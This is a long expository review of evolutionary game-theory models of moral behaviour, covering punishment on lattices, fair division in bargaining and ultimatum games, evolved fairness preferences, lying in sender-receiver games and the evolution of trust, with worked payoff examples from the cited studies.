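Moralists can come to dominate on a lattice. In one simulation, the pot is multiplied by 4.4, and a defector surrounded by four punishers is fined 0.1 in each group. The four strategies start out equally common. Defectors are the most common after 10 rounds, and cooperators are after 100. By round 500, cooperators and moralists occupy separate territories with defectors between them. By round 2,000, the cooperators are gone, and a few defectors survive among a large majority of moralists.

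Cooperators and moralists hardly compete directly, but each holds territory that borders the defectors. In a group with four cooperators, a defector earns 0.12 more than a contributor would in its place. In a group with four moralists, the fine reduces this advantage to 0.02. Defection is still profitable here, but punishment lets clusters of moralists hold territory that clusters of cooperators lose.

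If the fines are high enough to eliminate defectors early, moralists take much longer to win. With nobody left to punish, moralists and cooperators earn the same, and their territories change only by chance. Some simulations took up to ten million rounds to settle. Occasional mutations speed this up by producing new defectors, who put the cooperators at a disadvantage again.

Immoralists usually die out quickly, since they lose payoff both by punishing and by being punished. They can survive if punishing lowers their payoff very little. In one such case, cooperators vanish within 250 rounds, and moralists and immoralists together eliminate the defectors by round 12,000. The immoralists benefit from the moralists' contributions, and the moralists benefit from the punishing that immoralists do. This arrangement breaks down if punishers lose more payoff by punishing or if the fines increase.

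Helbing and colleagues call an agent a "moralist" if it contributes and punishes, but their simulation doesn't specify whether it does so out of conviction, anger or habit. They use countries that enforce an emissions treaty as an illustration, and they leave the evolution of moral feelings to future work. They do explain how enforcement can survive among people who would rather leave it to others, even though it lowers the enforcer's own payoff. This matters for moral preferences because a wish to punish wrongdoers would face the same disadvantage.

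### Do the results depend on the rules of the simulation?

Results from lattice models depend on how players revise their choices. In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that a lattice reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game when players tend to imitate neighbours who earn more. A year later, Marko Sysi-Aho and colleagues repeated the study with myopic best response and found that cooperation persisted even when its cost was very high. The lattice could raise or lower cooperation, depending on that cost.

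Roca and colleagues then tested best response on lattices, random networks and networks in which a few players have very many contacts. When half the players cooperated at the start, the results on all these networks were almost the same as in a well-mixed population. The exception was the stag hunt on lattices, where the outcome depended on the initial share of cooperators. So in Szabó and Szolnoki's prisoner's dilemmas, players avoid defection mainly because they care about one another, and living among neighbours adds little.

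Neighbours matter more when players imitate each other, but how much they help depends on the game and the copying rule. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) found that lattices clearly help in the prisoner's dilemma only when players always copy their most successful neighbour. In stag hunts, they also help under other copying rules. Salahshour and Couzin found that players with fixed strategies could evolve to cooperate on a lattice if their chance of reproducing grew exponentially with payoff, but not if it was proportional to payoff. Their altruists, who can see each other's preferences, cooperated under both rules.

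Helbing and colleagues obtained similar results with groups of up to 25 and on random networks where everyone has four neighbours. But they used a single imitation rule with K = 0.5, so their study does not establish that moralists would win under best response.

In Szabó and Szolnoki's model, noise blurs the boundaries between cooperation, defection and the chessboard pattern in proportion to its level, K. But some noise is necessary, because players who never make a choice that lowers their utility can get stuck in a patchwork of small chessboards that don't line up. In Wang and Szolnoki's well-mixed population, by contrast, the noise level doesn't affect the conditions under which each type survives.

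The number of neighbours can also have opposing effects on cooperation. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (Takesue, 2026) adds a third option to the snowdrift game, solving the problem alone at a fixed cost. Let c be each person's cost when two people share the work. With four neighbours, cooperation appears if working alone costs more than 1.75c and the benefit is above 2.33c. With eight neighbours, the minimum benefit falls to 2.14c, but working alone must cost more than 1.875c. Cooperation can therefore appear in smaller neighbourhoods even when working alone costs less, but it must bring a larger benefit.

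Mathematicians have proved some general results about networks, though for players with fixed strategies. In the best-known result, selection favours cooperation in the donation game if b/c, the ratio of benefit to cost, is greater than k, the number of neighbours. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, cooperation would succeed among players with two neighbours each but not on a square lattice, where each has four. The rule assumes a very large population in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, and no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. When a player dies, all its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy.

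It also assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs barely influence who is copied. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, explain that exact methods now cover any network under weak selection, although the largest population they report has about 5,000 players. Under stronger selection, exact solutions are feasible only for special networks, such as a star, where everyone is connected to one central player. At K = 0.25, a selfish cooperator in the donation game almost always switches to defection when its turn comes, so selection is far from weak. Researchers studying unselfish agents on a lattice at that noise level still have to rely on simulations and approximate arguments about which patches grow.

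## How does fair division evolve?

Two people who have to divide a windfall both gain from reaching an agreement, and even a purely selfish person may have good reason to ask for half, so they do not face a prisoner's dilemma. Many unequal divisions are also stable, however, and a theory has to explain why people so often settle on the equal one.

Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, study this problem with a game that John Nash devised. Each player demands a share without knowing the other's demand. Both get what they asked for if the demands add up to no more than the total, and otherwise both get nothing. When Jill demands 10 per cent, Jack does best to demand 90, and when Jack demands 90, Jill does best to demand 10. Every pair of demands that adds up to the whole is therefore a Nash equilibrium, yet people who play this game in experiments split the money equally.

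### Three demands

In the 1990s the philosopher Brian Skyrms reduced the game to three strategies: a modest player demands one third, a fair player one half and a greedy player two thirds. A player earns the following:

| | Other is modest | Other is fair | Other is greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest player | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair player | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Greedy player | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Demanding half is the only one of these strategies that is evolutionarily stable. When everyone is fair, a modest mutant gets less than half and a greedy one gets nothing. But a population that is half modest and half greedy is also stable. Modest players always earn 1/3, and greedy players earn 2/3 half of the time, so both average 1/3. A rare fair player averages only 1/4, because it gets nothing when its partner is greedy. Everyone in this mixture does worse than in a fair population, where the average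 payoff is 1/2.

Under the replicator equation, the outcome depends on the starting mix. If the three types are equally common, modest and fair players both earn 1/3 and greedy players earn 2/9. As the greedy players decline, fair players pull ahead and eventually take over. If the population starts with 45 per cent modest, 10 per cent fair and 45 per cent greedy players, the fair players earn the least, 0.275, and die out.

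Alexander and Skyrms measured how often fair division evolves in a finer version of the game, in which players divide ten dimes. From 100,000 random starting points, 62,209 populations ended with everyone demanding five. Another 27,469 ended in a mixture of players who demand four and players who demand six, and 8,801 in a mixture of three and seven. Nearly all the rest ended in a mixture of two and eight. Fair division was therefore the most common result, but more than a third of the populations did not reach it.

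Random experiments can free a population from a trap. The economist Peyton Young proved that as they become rarer, the share of time the population spends in fair division approaches one. But escaping the trap may take an extremely long time. In the mixture of four and six, a third of the players demand six, and demanding five becomes profitable only when that share drops below a fifth. In a population of 10,000, 1,334 of the players who demand six must try demanding five at the same time.

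### When like meets like

Skyrms found a quicker way out of the trap by letting players meet their own type more often than they would by chance. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, confirmed the effect in their own simulations. With an assortativity, r, of 0.2 for all three types, the trap almost disappears.

Let x be the share of modest players in the trap. A greedy player now meets a modest one with probability (1 − r)x, so the two types earn the same when x = 1/[2(1 − r)]. A rare fair player meets another fair player with probability r and a modest one with probability 1/2. It therefore earns (r + 1/2)/2, which is more than the 1/3 that the other two types earn if r is above 1/6.

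D'Arms and colleagues object to giving every type the same r. Fair players benefit from meeting each other, but modest players get a third whomever they meet, and greedy players do best to avoid each other. Much of the effect in Skyrms's model comes from making greedy players meet each other more often. At r = 0.2, this lowers the share of greedy players in the trap from 50 to 37.5 per cent, which leaves more modest partners for a fair newcomer. If only fair players meet their own kind more often, a fair newcomer to the original trap earns 0.3, less than the one third that the other players earn, and cannot invade.

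The simulations support this. When D'Arms and colleagues let only the fair players seek each other out, the trap returned. When greedy players also avoided each other to the same degree, the range of starting points that led to the trap grew by about 67 per cent. Lowering the payoffs of choosy players enlarged the range by roughly another 13 per cent, because modest players don't need to search.

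Shared genes or shared teachers could give all types the same r, as among the siblings and schoolmates in Alger and Weibull's examples. D'Arms and colleagues accept that this is reasonable if people learn their demands by direct imitation or instruction. But Skyrms wanted his explanation to also cover people who think about what to demand, and they would not simply copy those around them. For example, a sensible newcomer to a group of modest people would ask for two thirds.

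### Bargaining with neighbours

In Alexander and Skyrms's model, assortativity arises from where players are located, without anyone seeking it. They placed 10,000 players on a square lattice, where each divided ten dimes with its eight nearest neighbours and then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had earned more. Fair division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 for the replicator equation. In every run where it failed, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players had demanded five dimes at the start.

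Fair patches expand because of what players earn at their edges. Suppose a patch borders a mixture of players who demand four and six. A player there who demands six earns nothing from its three fair neighbours and at most 30 from the other five. The fair players facing it earn 35, and those one row further back earn 40, so the patch expands. A player who demands nine can briefly do better. If five of its neighbours demand one, it earns 45 and its neighbours copy it. But then it is surrounded by others who demand nine, they all earn little, and the fair players regain the ground.

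Alexander and Skyrms also checked that the result depended on fixed neighbours rather than on the copying rule. When each player drew eight new neighbours at random every generation, fair division won only 68 per cent of the time. With either fixed or random neighbours, the results hardly changed when players copied successful neighbours in proportion to their earnings instead of always copying the best. *Evolutionary explanations of distributive justice*, a direct reply to D'Arms and colleagues, also uses a spatial model, which reaches fair division more reliably than their model or Skyrms's.

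This is a good answer for people who stay where they are and learn from those nearby, but it is weaker for people who can choose their partners, the case D'Arms and colleagues had in mind. The lattice model leaves out this choice, so a greedy player cannot leave when its neighbours become greedy too.

People can also escape unfair division by refusing to cooperate. In most bargaining models, players are given the resource they divide, but *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation* (Wagner, 2012) has them hunt a stag together first. Suppose the stag is worth 6 and a hare 2.5. A modest player would get only 2 from the stag, so does better to hunt hare. Greedy players then have nobody to exploit, and the trap is no longer stable. Wagner finds that fair division evolves from more starting points even when the hare is worth less than a third of the stag and the trap remains stable. Working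 together for a resource seems closer to ordinary life than receiving a windfall, and the result doesn't require assortativity.

In all these models, half is the fair share because the players are in the same position. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, reviews a theory by Jean-Baptiste André and colleagues that covers unequal positions. André and colleagues argue that people evolved to be recognised as good partners, and therefore use their moral sense to look for the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains. Suppose two people divide 10 units, and without an agreement one would have 4 and the other would have nothing. The first should get 7 and the second 3, so that both gain 3. A strategy of always demanding half could not produce this judgement.

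### Why low offers should win

Fairness evolves less easily in the ultimatum game, because the responder moves last and gains nothing by rejecting an offer. *Fairness VS Reason*, a set of notes on a 2000 paper by Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund, describes the usual evolutionary version. Each player has its own p and q. It offers p as proposer, rejects offers below q as responder, and is equally likely to play either role.

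Suppose everyone offers 0.4 of the sum and rejects anything less. A mutant who would accept 0.1 earns the same as everyone else, since nobody offers so little, so such mutants can become more common by random drift. Once they exceed two thirds of the population, a proposer who offers 0.1 earns more on average than the 0.6 kept by one who offers 0.4. Low offers then spread, and responders who reject them lose money. Selection therefore pushes both offers and acceptance thresholds towards zero.

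Nowak, Page and Sigmund showed that reputation can stop the decline. Suppose proposers normally offer 0.4, but offer only 0.1 when they learn that a responder would accept it. If they learn this 10 per cent of the time, that responder receives 0.37 on average, while one who insists on 0.4 receives 0.4. Even occasional information therefore keeps low thresholds from drifting into a fair population.

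Moving from low offers to fair ones requires more information. Proposers who give 0.4 only to responders who insist on it do as well as those who always offer little, if they can always tell who insists. Their numbers can then drift upwards, and once they exceed a quarter of the population, insisting on 0.4 earns more than accepting 0.1 from everyone. But refusing a low offer in this model loses a little now and brings better offers later, so the model does not explain why people reject offers when nobody will hear about the refusal.

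### Fair offers by accident

In 2013 David Rand and three colleagues obtained fair offers in simulations of one-shot anonymous games by adding two sources of chance. Players misjudge how well others are doing, and mutation keeps introducing new strategies. Across a range of settings, average offers were between 30 and 50 per cent of the sum and average thresholds between 25 and 40 per cent, close to what people do in experiments.

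A high threshold gives an advantage when two types compete. Suppose a yielding player offers 0.2 and accepts 0.2 or more, while a demanding player offers 0.4 and accepts 0.4 or more. Two players of the same type earn 0.5 each on average. When the types meet, the demanding player rejects the yielding player's offer, and both get nothing. When the demanding player proposes, it keeps 0.6 and the yielding player gets 0.4. Over both roles, the demanding player averages 0.3 and the yielding player 0.2, so both earn less than they would against their own type, but the yielding player loses more.

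A rare demanding player still does badly, because it earns 0.3 while the yielding majority earn 0.5 from each other. Demanding players earn more than yielding players only when they make up over 40 per cent of the population, whereas yielding players need over 60 per cent. When selection is weak, drift therefore carries populations from yielding to demanding more often than the reverse.

Mutation explains why proposers offer more than they would themselves accept. It keeps responders' acceptance thresholds varied, so a more generous offer is less likely to be rejected. In the extreme case where thresholds are spread evenly from nothing to the whole sum, responders accept an offer of a share p with probability p. The proposer then earns p(1 − p) of the sum on average, which is highest at p = 1/2.

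Arranging players on a lattice can have the same effect as drift. In 2012, Attila Szolnoki, Matjaž Perc and György Szabó studied "empathetic" players on a lattice, who offer exactly what they would accept. The yielding and demanding players above are both of this kind. On a straight border between them, each has three neighbours of its own type and one of the other. If every pair plays both roles, the demanding player earns 3.6 and the yielding one 3.4, so the fairer offer spreads. The advantage would reverse for players who insisted on more than half. The study's full simulations gave more complicated results. With a limited set of possible offers, they produced stable mixtures, travelling waves and cycles in which strategies displace one another in turn.

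### When the taste for fairness evolves

In the models so far, players inherit demands, offers and thresholds. In others, they inherit a dislike of inequality and choose their own actions. Güth and Yaari's original paper on indirect evolution took this approach to the ultimatum game. Torsell recounts in *Egalitarianism and Evolution* that preferences for rejecting low offers could spread in that model because players saw each other's preferences. Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler later showed that such preferences can persist in a simplified game where players know only how common each type of player is.

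Kim and Lee (2023), in *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game*, examine bargaining over a prize of unknown size. The prize is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. One player bids x, the other sees this and bids y, and both receive their bids if the prize turns out to be at least x + y. The chance of agreement is therefore 1 − x − y, and each player's expected payoff is their bid times this chance. A selfish player maximises that payoff. A fair player maximises

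utility = expected payoff − d × (x − y)²,

where d is the strength of the dislike of unequal bids.

Two selfish players bid too much. The first bids 1/2 because this forces the second down to 1/4, and they agree only a quarter of the time. Two fair players with d = 1 bid about 0.31 and 0.33 and agree 36 per cent of the time. Averaged over both positions, the payoffs at d = 1 are as follows:

| | Against a selfish player | Against a fair player |
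|---|---|---|
| Selfish player | 0.094 | 0.107 |
| Fair player | 0.119 | 0.115 |

Fair players earn more than selfish players against both fair and selfish opponents, so selfish players disappear. As with spite in the lake example, the gain comes from how the opponent responds. A selfish first bidder who knows that the second bidder is fair expects a high bid in reply, and so bids 0.3 instead of 0.5.

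When types are hidden, a selfish bidder has no reason to bid less. In a population that is almost entirely selfish, it bids 1/2 and the rare fair player answers with 0.375, which leaves only a one-in-eight chance of agreement. Averaged over both positions, the fair player earns 0.081 and selfish players earn 0.094. In Kim and Lee's simulations, selfish players take over from most starting points, although both types can coexist if fair players are common at first and care strongly about equality.

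Kim and Lee write that their result fails with even slight uncertainty about the opponent's type, but they model greater uncertainty, in which players know only the share of each type. Their analysis therefore confirms what Ok and Vega-Redondo, and Dekel and colleagues, found about hidden preferences, but it doesn't show how much uncertainty fairness can withstand. On a circle of 100 players who interacted with neighbours up to ten places away but knew the types only of those next to them, fair players sometimes took over and sometimes coexisted with selfish ones.

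In Torsell's model, players rely on experience instead of this knowledge. They divide a fixed sum in repeated encounters with the same partner, and each makes the demand that is best for it given how often that partner has made each demand so far. Fair-minded players have Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, with equal weights on being behind and being ahead. Suppose the sum is 10, the possible demands are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and both weights are 1/4. If the partner has sometimes demanded 5 and sometimes 7.5, a selfish player asks for 2.5 once more than half of those demands have been for 7.5. A fair-minded player keeps asking for 5 until the proportion passes 71 per cent, because it values the smaller share of an unequal division less than a selfish player does.

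Over many such encounters, fair-minded players earn more than selfish ones. Torsell finds that they take over from any starting share above zero, provided that types with higher payoffs grow faster. The result depends on how quickly each pair learns to agree and which agreement it reaches, so it does not apply to strangers who meet once.

### Resentment in small groups

Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, compared evolved behaviour with laboratory data. Their simulated agents play a public goods game in groups of four and can pay to punish members who contributed less than they did. Each unit spent on punishment takes three from its target. Agents inherit a contribution level and a propensity to punish, k, the amount they spend per unit of difference in contributions. Both traits start at zero.

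Agents also have a rule for when to change their behaviour. Hetzer and Sornette tested a selfish rule, which responds to a fall in the agent's own earnings, and six rules based on concern about inequality. Under the most successful rule, an agent is dissatisfied if it contributed at least as much as the others on average but earned no more than they did. It then randomly changes how much it contributes and how much it punishes others.

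With this rule, k settled at about 1/4. Its median was statistically indistinguishable from the median in three experiments with students in Zurich and Boston (p = 0.943), while the other six rules gave clearly different results. Selfish agents hardly punished. When Hetzer and Sornette let the rules compete in pairs, dislike of being behind took over every time, even though the populations started with the rival rule. Agents who disliked being behind changed their behaviour less erratically, became richer and lived longer.

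Group size may explain much of this. If one of four equal contributors gives one unit less, that member ends up one unit ahead of the others. When the other three punish, the member loses 9k and each punisher loses k. This changes the lead to 1 − 8k, so free riding gives no relative advantage once k is above 1/8.

Punishing a single free rider also hardly lowers the punisher's fitness, because agents in the simulation survive and reproduce according to how they do compared with their own group. In a group of four, someone who spends 1 to take 3 from a free rider lowers the average payoff of the other three by 1 as well. In a group of ten, the others' average would fall by only 1/3, and the punisher would drop behind. *Fairness VS Reason* likewise notes that explanations of the ultimatum game based on a rival's relative advantage hold only for very small groups.

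The match with the experiments is still impressive, because Hetzer and Sornette did not adjust k to fit the data. But they excluded the punishment of generous members, which is common in some cultures, and their comparison covers only Western students. Their companion paper, *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, derives a similar result mathematically and deliberately neglects the difference between fitness and preference. Its agents maximise their payoff relative to the rest of the group, so they need no concern for fairness beyond a wish not to fall behind.

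### A motive or only a pattern?

Volkov's *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* reports critics' complaint that evolutionary simulations of morality do not specify what they are supposed to explain. The complaint applies to Skyrms's model, in which a player demands half whether it cares about equality, follows a custom or has learned that other demands fail. Skyrms called his result perhaps the beginning of an explanation of our concept of justice, but D'Arms and colleagues doubt that a tendency to demand half has much to do with that concept.

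The division game and the ultimatum models therefore produce fair behaviour but not a motive for it. Even the "empathetic" players lack one, since their offers equal their thresholds only because the modellers require it. Kim and Lee and Torsell do model a motive, since their fair players value equality itself and adjust their choices to the situation. Hetzer and Sornette's agents fall in between, because they respond to unfair treatment, but only by trying something else at random.

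Only one of these three motives would lead someone to share in a dictator game, where the recipient cannot respond. Hetzer and Sornette's agents object only to being behind, so as dictators they would keep everything. The fair-minded player in Torsell's example would also keep everything, because the weight on its dislike of being ahead is below 1/2, the level at which Fehr and Schmidt's dictators start to share. Kim and Lee's fair player, with d = 1, would give away 37.5 per cent, but selection reliably favours it only when others can observe its preferences.

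## Can honesty and trustworthiness evolve in the same way?

Researchers simulated fair offers, another kind of moral behaviour, with methods developed for studying cooperation. In 2018 Capraro and Perc urged researchers to study other kinds too. They argued that cooperation is one moral behaviour among several, because most people say it is the right thing to do in a social dilemma, and that the same methods should work for the others.

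Capraro and Perc paired these behaviours, some of which appear as moral rules in societies around the world, with simple games. A trust game, or a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves second, can represent returning favours. Games in which players carry group labels can represent helping one's group, and a dictator game in which the dictator takes money can represent respect for property. The sender-receiver game measures honesty. Capraro and Perc then studied honesty and trust with several co-authors.

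### A game of lying

Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019), in *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*, used Erat and Gneezy's version of the sender-receiver game, in which the receiver has to guess the sender's die roll. A receiver who believes the sender's report repeats it, and one who doesn't picks one of the other five numbers at random. A correct guess gives both players 0. A wrong guess gives the sender x and the receiver y:

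| | Receiver believes | Receiver disbelieves |
|---|---|---|
| Sender tells the truth | 0, 0 | x, y |
| Sender lies | x, y | 4x/5, 4y/5 |

The 4/5 appears because a receiver who disbelieves a lie still has a one-in-five chance of picking the true number.

The signs of x and y define four kinds of lie. If the receiver believes the lie, a black lie benefits the sender and harms the receiver, an altruistic white lie harms the sender and benefits the receiver, a Pareto white lie benefits both, and a spiteful lie harms both.

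All four have the same mixed equilibrium, in which players choose at random. Suppose the sender tells the truth with probability p. A receiver who believes the message guesses wrong with probability 1 − p, and one who disbelieves it guesses wrong with probability p + (4/5)(1 − p). These are equal when p is 1/6, so the receiver then has no reason to prefer either response. The same calculation for the sender shows that the receiver believes the message with probability 1/6. The message is worthless at this equilibrium, since a sender who ignored the die and named a number at random would also be right one time in six.

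For spiteful and Pareto white lies, the game also has equilibria in which nobody randomises. With spiteful lies, both players want a correct guess, so it is an equilibrium for the sender to tell the truth and the receiver to believe it, or for the sender to lie and the receiver to disbelieve it. With Pareto white lies, both want a wrong guess, so the equilibria are a truthful sender with a disbelieving receiver and a lying sender with a believing one. With black and altruistic lies, one player wants a correct guess and the other a wrong one, so one of them always has a reason to switch.

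### When truth survives

Capraro and colleagues simulated well-mixed populations of 500 to 1,000 players. A coin toss decides who is the sender in each encounter, so every player has a strategy for both roles. Two randomly chosen players each play four games, and one copies the other's whole strategy according to the usual rule, with K = 0.1. Capraro and colleagues varied x and y between −1 and 1 and averaged the results over up to 2,000 runs.

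| Kind of lie | Sender's payoff (x) | Receiver's payoff (y) | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | Negative | Negative | Everyone tells the truth and believes |
| Black | Positive | Negative | Most lie and most disbelieve |
| Altruistic white | Negative | Positive | Most lie and most disbelieve |
| Pareto white | Positive | Positive | Truth with disbelief or lying with belief, depending on the payoffs |

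Honest communication takes over only where nobody can gain by lying. Capraro and colleagues attribute this to imitation, because both players get their highest payoff when one tells the truth and the other believes it. The starting mix probably matters too. Half the players begin as truth-tellers and half as believers, and when lies are spiteful, truth and belief are the better choices as long as both shares are above 1/6. If both shares started below 1/6, the population would be pushed towards lying and disbelief.

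With black lies, each behaviour undermines itself because belief makes lying profitable, lying makes disbelief the better response, and disbelief gives senders a slight reason to tell the truth. The results depend on the payoffs and mostly differ from the mixed equilibrium. At y = −0.5, for example, players who lie and disbelieve make up about 90 per cent of the population when x is small and nearly all of it when x is larger.

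Truth-telling in this game is also not always honest. With Pareto white lies, many populations end up with senders who tell the truth and receivers who never believe them. The economist Matthias Sutter uses the term "sophisticated deception" for telling the truth because one expects not to be believed. Counting true statements would therefore overstate how much honesty had evolved.

### Why having less at stake can help

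Surprisingly, when a black lie brings the sender almost nothing (around 0.01), nearly the whole population ends up lying and believing, even though receivers lose far more from these lies than senders gain.

A later model suggests why. Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, replaced the die with a coin, so that disbelieving a lie always reveals the truth. They also gave players permanent roles. Senders win when the receiver guesses wrong, receivers win when the guess is right, and players copy only others in their own role. Let L be the share of liars among senders and B the share of believers among receivers. In a very large population, with a suitable unit of time,

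dL/dt = (senders' stake) × L(1 − L)(2B − 1)

dB/dt = −(receivers' stake) × B(1 − B)(2L − 1),

where a role's stake is the difference between its payoffs from winning and losing. Lying spreads while more than half the receivers believe, and belief declines while more than half the senders lie. The population therefore cycles around an even mix forever.

In a finite population, chance soon breaks the cycle and one strategy takes over in each role. The role with more at stake usually loses. Its members copy winners more readily, so they settle on one strategy first, and the other role can then adopt the strategy that beats theirs. In large populations this outcome is practically certain. If senders have more at stake, receivers end up guessing correctly, but senders aren't necessarily honest. From an even start, half of these populations end up with truth-tellers and believers, and the other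 half with liars and disbelievers.

The same process would explain the trusted liars. Receivers who stand to lose 0.5 quickly learn to believe, because half the senders are truthful at the start. Senders with only 0.01 to gain change slowly, and by the time lying has spread, there may be no disbelievers left to copy. The explanation depends on players never trying a strategy that has died out. A single new disbeliever among these receivers would do well, so Vieira and Fontanari's result applies more to populations that only imitate than to those that also experiment.

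### Neighbours and groups

*Lying on networks* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2020) tested whether interacting only with neighbours protects honesty, as it can protect cooperation. The model placed 500 players in a ring, linked each to the four nearest, and added random links. Two of the networks had averages of about 31 and 124 random links. Players interacted only with players they were linked to, but could copy anyone.

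These networks make honesty more likely to survive black lies, but only when the sender gains less than the receiver loses. With x = 0.2 and y = −1, truth with belief disappears in a well-mixed population but reaches between 10 and 20 per cent on the networks. Lying with disbelief falls from 80 to about 50 per cent, but lying with belief more than doubles from 15 per cent, so much of the change is that more liars are believed. Every run that the researchers inspected ended with all players using one strategy, so a figure of 10 per cent means that one run in ten became entirely honest, not that a tenth of the players in each run were honest.

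The networks promote Pareto white lies. When a wrong guess gives the sender 0.6 and the receiver 0.4, nearly every run on a network ends with senders lying and receivers believing them, compared with slightly under 80 per cent of runs in a well-mixed population. These lies harm nobody, so it is unclear that their spread is a moral loss.

A lie can also reach many people at once. *Evolution of honesty in higher-order social networks* (Kumar, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2021) models one sender addressing a group, where each receiver's payoff depends on how many others are misled. If a rumour sends shoppers to the wrong shop, for example, those who ignore it benefit because they face less competition at the right one. In one setting, a receiver earns 0.3 less by guessing wrong than by guessing right when nobody else is misled, and 0.8 less when everyone else is.

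Truth with belief almost never evolved in a well-mixed population with these group effects, but it reached almost 70 per cent when players belonged to overlapping groups of four. The advantage shrank as groups grew and was nearly gone at ten members. Truth with belief also persisted, at levels from about 17 to over 60 per cent, on four networks of recorded face-to-face contacts at a primary school, a high school, an office and a conference. Because the payoffs were hypothetical, these figures don't estimate how honest people in those places were.

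### Trust disappears first

Kumar, Capraro and Perc (2020), in *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, simplified the trust game to two choices for each role. The truster either keeps 1 unit or sends a fixed part of it, m, which triples as usual. The trustee either keeps everything or returns a fraction q. With m = 1 and q = 1/2, the payoffs are:

| | Truster | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Truster sends nothing | 1 | 0 |
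| Truster sends, trustee returns half | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Truster sends, trustee keeps everything | 0 | 3 |

Trusting is worthwhile here only if more than two thirds of trustees are trustworthy. At the start of each simulation only half of them are trustworthy, and these earn less than trustees who keep everything. In a well-mixed population of 500, with players taking either role at random, trust vanishes after about 40 rounds of copying. In each round, every player has one chance on average to change strategy. When trust vanishes, about 85 per cent of players are untrustworthy and 15 per cent are trustworthy.

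Once nobody sends money, the remaining trustworthy trustees earn the same as untrustworthy ones, so selection no longer acts on the difference. How many trustworthy players remain depends on how much they lost while players still sent money. They make up about half the population when q is close to zero, and a smaller share as q rises.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the simulations on square, triangular and hexagonal lattices, on random networks and on scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many links. Trust survived almost nowhere. The payoffs may be one reason why interacting with neighbours helps trust so little. If all trustees keep everything, sending the full unit is the donation game, because the truster loses 1 and the trustee gains 3. Returning half only moves 1.5 from the trustee to the truster. A cluster of trustworthy trusters therefore earns no more on average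 than a cluster of trusters who betray one another, so clustering gives trustworthiness no advantage.

The exception was a scale-free network on which players compared their total payoffs rather than their average per link. With m = 0.1 and q = 0.8, nearly half the players were trusting but not trustworthy, and only about 2 per cent were both trusting and trustworthy. That share rose to about 15 per cent with q = 0.3. This is weak evidence for the evolution of trust. At q = 0.3, a truster who sends 0.1 gets back only 0.09, so trusting loses money even when the trustee is trustworthy. Players with many links also tend to have high total payoffs whatever their strategy, which may be why others copy them.

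Adding one "good samaritan", who always trusted and always returned money, kept a small share of the other 499 players trusting. Raising the noise to K = 10 left about 10 per cent of players trusting, but only about 1 per cent both trusting and trustworthy.

### Later trust models

In *Evolution of trust in structured populations*, Wang (2023) analysed a model in which each player is an investor, a trustworthy trustee or an untrustworthy one. An investor puts in 1 unit. In one example, a trustworthy trustee earns 1.8 and gives the investor 1.8, while an untrustworthy trustee earns 2 and gives nothing. Without untrustworthy trustees, the population settles at about 31 per cent investors and 69 per cent trustworthy trustees, but investors die out once untrustworthy trustees enter.

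Investors could return to a well-mixed population if more than 56 per cent (1/1.8) of the trustees were trustworthy. When each player has four fixed neighbours, the threshold rises to between 65 and 89 per cent, depending on the copying rule. Trustworthy trustees can therefore persist in larger numbers when neighbours are fixed, but mainly because it is harder for anyone to start trusting them. These results assume that payoffs barely influence copying.

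*To Be a Truster or Not to Be* (Lim and Masuda, 2024) extended the game to groups whose members take both roles. Trust again failed in a well-mixed population, even when each additional investment was worth more than the last. But on a square lattice of 1,024 players, trust and trustworthiness could spread together if trustworthy trustees earned enough compared with untrustworthy ones.

This differs from what Kumar and colleagues found on lattices, and the payoffs may explain why. In the two-player case of Lim and Masuda's game, an investor and a trustworthy trustee might each gain 0.8, whereas an untrustworthy trustee gains 1 and the investor loses 1. Trustworthiness here increases the total payoff instead of only dividing it, so a cluster of trustworthy players has a gain to share. On networks with a few highly connected players, trust spread much more widely if those players began as trusting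 and trustworthy.

### A baseline without motives

The agents in these models have no moral preferences, so they neither value the truth nor mind betraying anyone. The models therefore give a baseline for how much honesty and trustworthiness would evolve from payoffs alone. Little of either evolves except in small groups, on some networks, and where lies harm everyone.

People are more honest and trustworthy than the baseline predicts. Many refuse to lie even when lying would benefit them, and in one-shot anonymous trust games many send money and receive a substantial part of it back. Kumar and colleagues cite experiments in which neither misunderstanding nor a taste for risk explains this behaviour. Moral preferences could explain the difference from the baseline, but so could habits carried over from daily life.

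Adding a moral term to the agents' utility wouldn't explain how honesty evolves, because a sender who passes up a profitable lie still earns less than a liar unless honesty brings some other gain. Biologists have modelled how to remove the liar's advantage. In the Philip Sidney game, a sender who may be in need can send a signal that lowers its own fitness, and a related receiver decides whether to give up a resource. Honest signalling can evolve if the signal lowers fitness enough. Punishment can also support it when signals have little effect on fitness and the two sides' interests conflict only moderately. Both solutions make lying unprofitable, so they too work even if senders don't value honesty itself.

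### Honesty under watchful eyes

Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016), in *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance*, propose that honesty has a different benefit, attracting better partners. Their hypothesis is verbal, without equations or simulations. They use "honesty" broadly, to mean giving up a gain because a rule assigns it to someone else.

In this argument, people who can choose whom to work with benefit from strategic vigilance, the ability to judge whether a potential partner means to cooperate. The Martu, for example, chose generous hunters as partners more often than skilled ones. Once others are vigilant, convincing them of one's good intentions becomes valuable.

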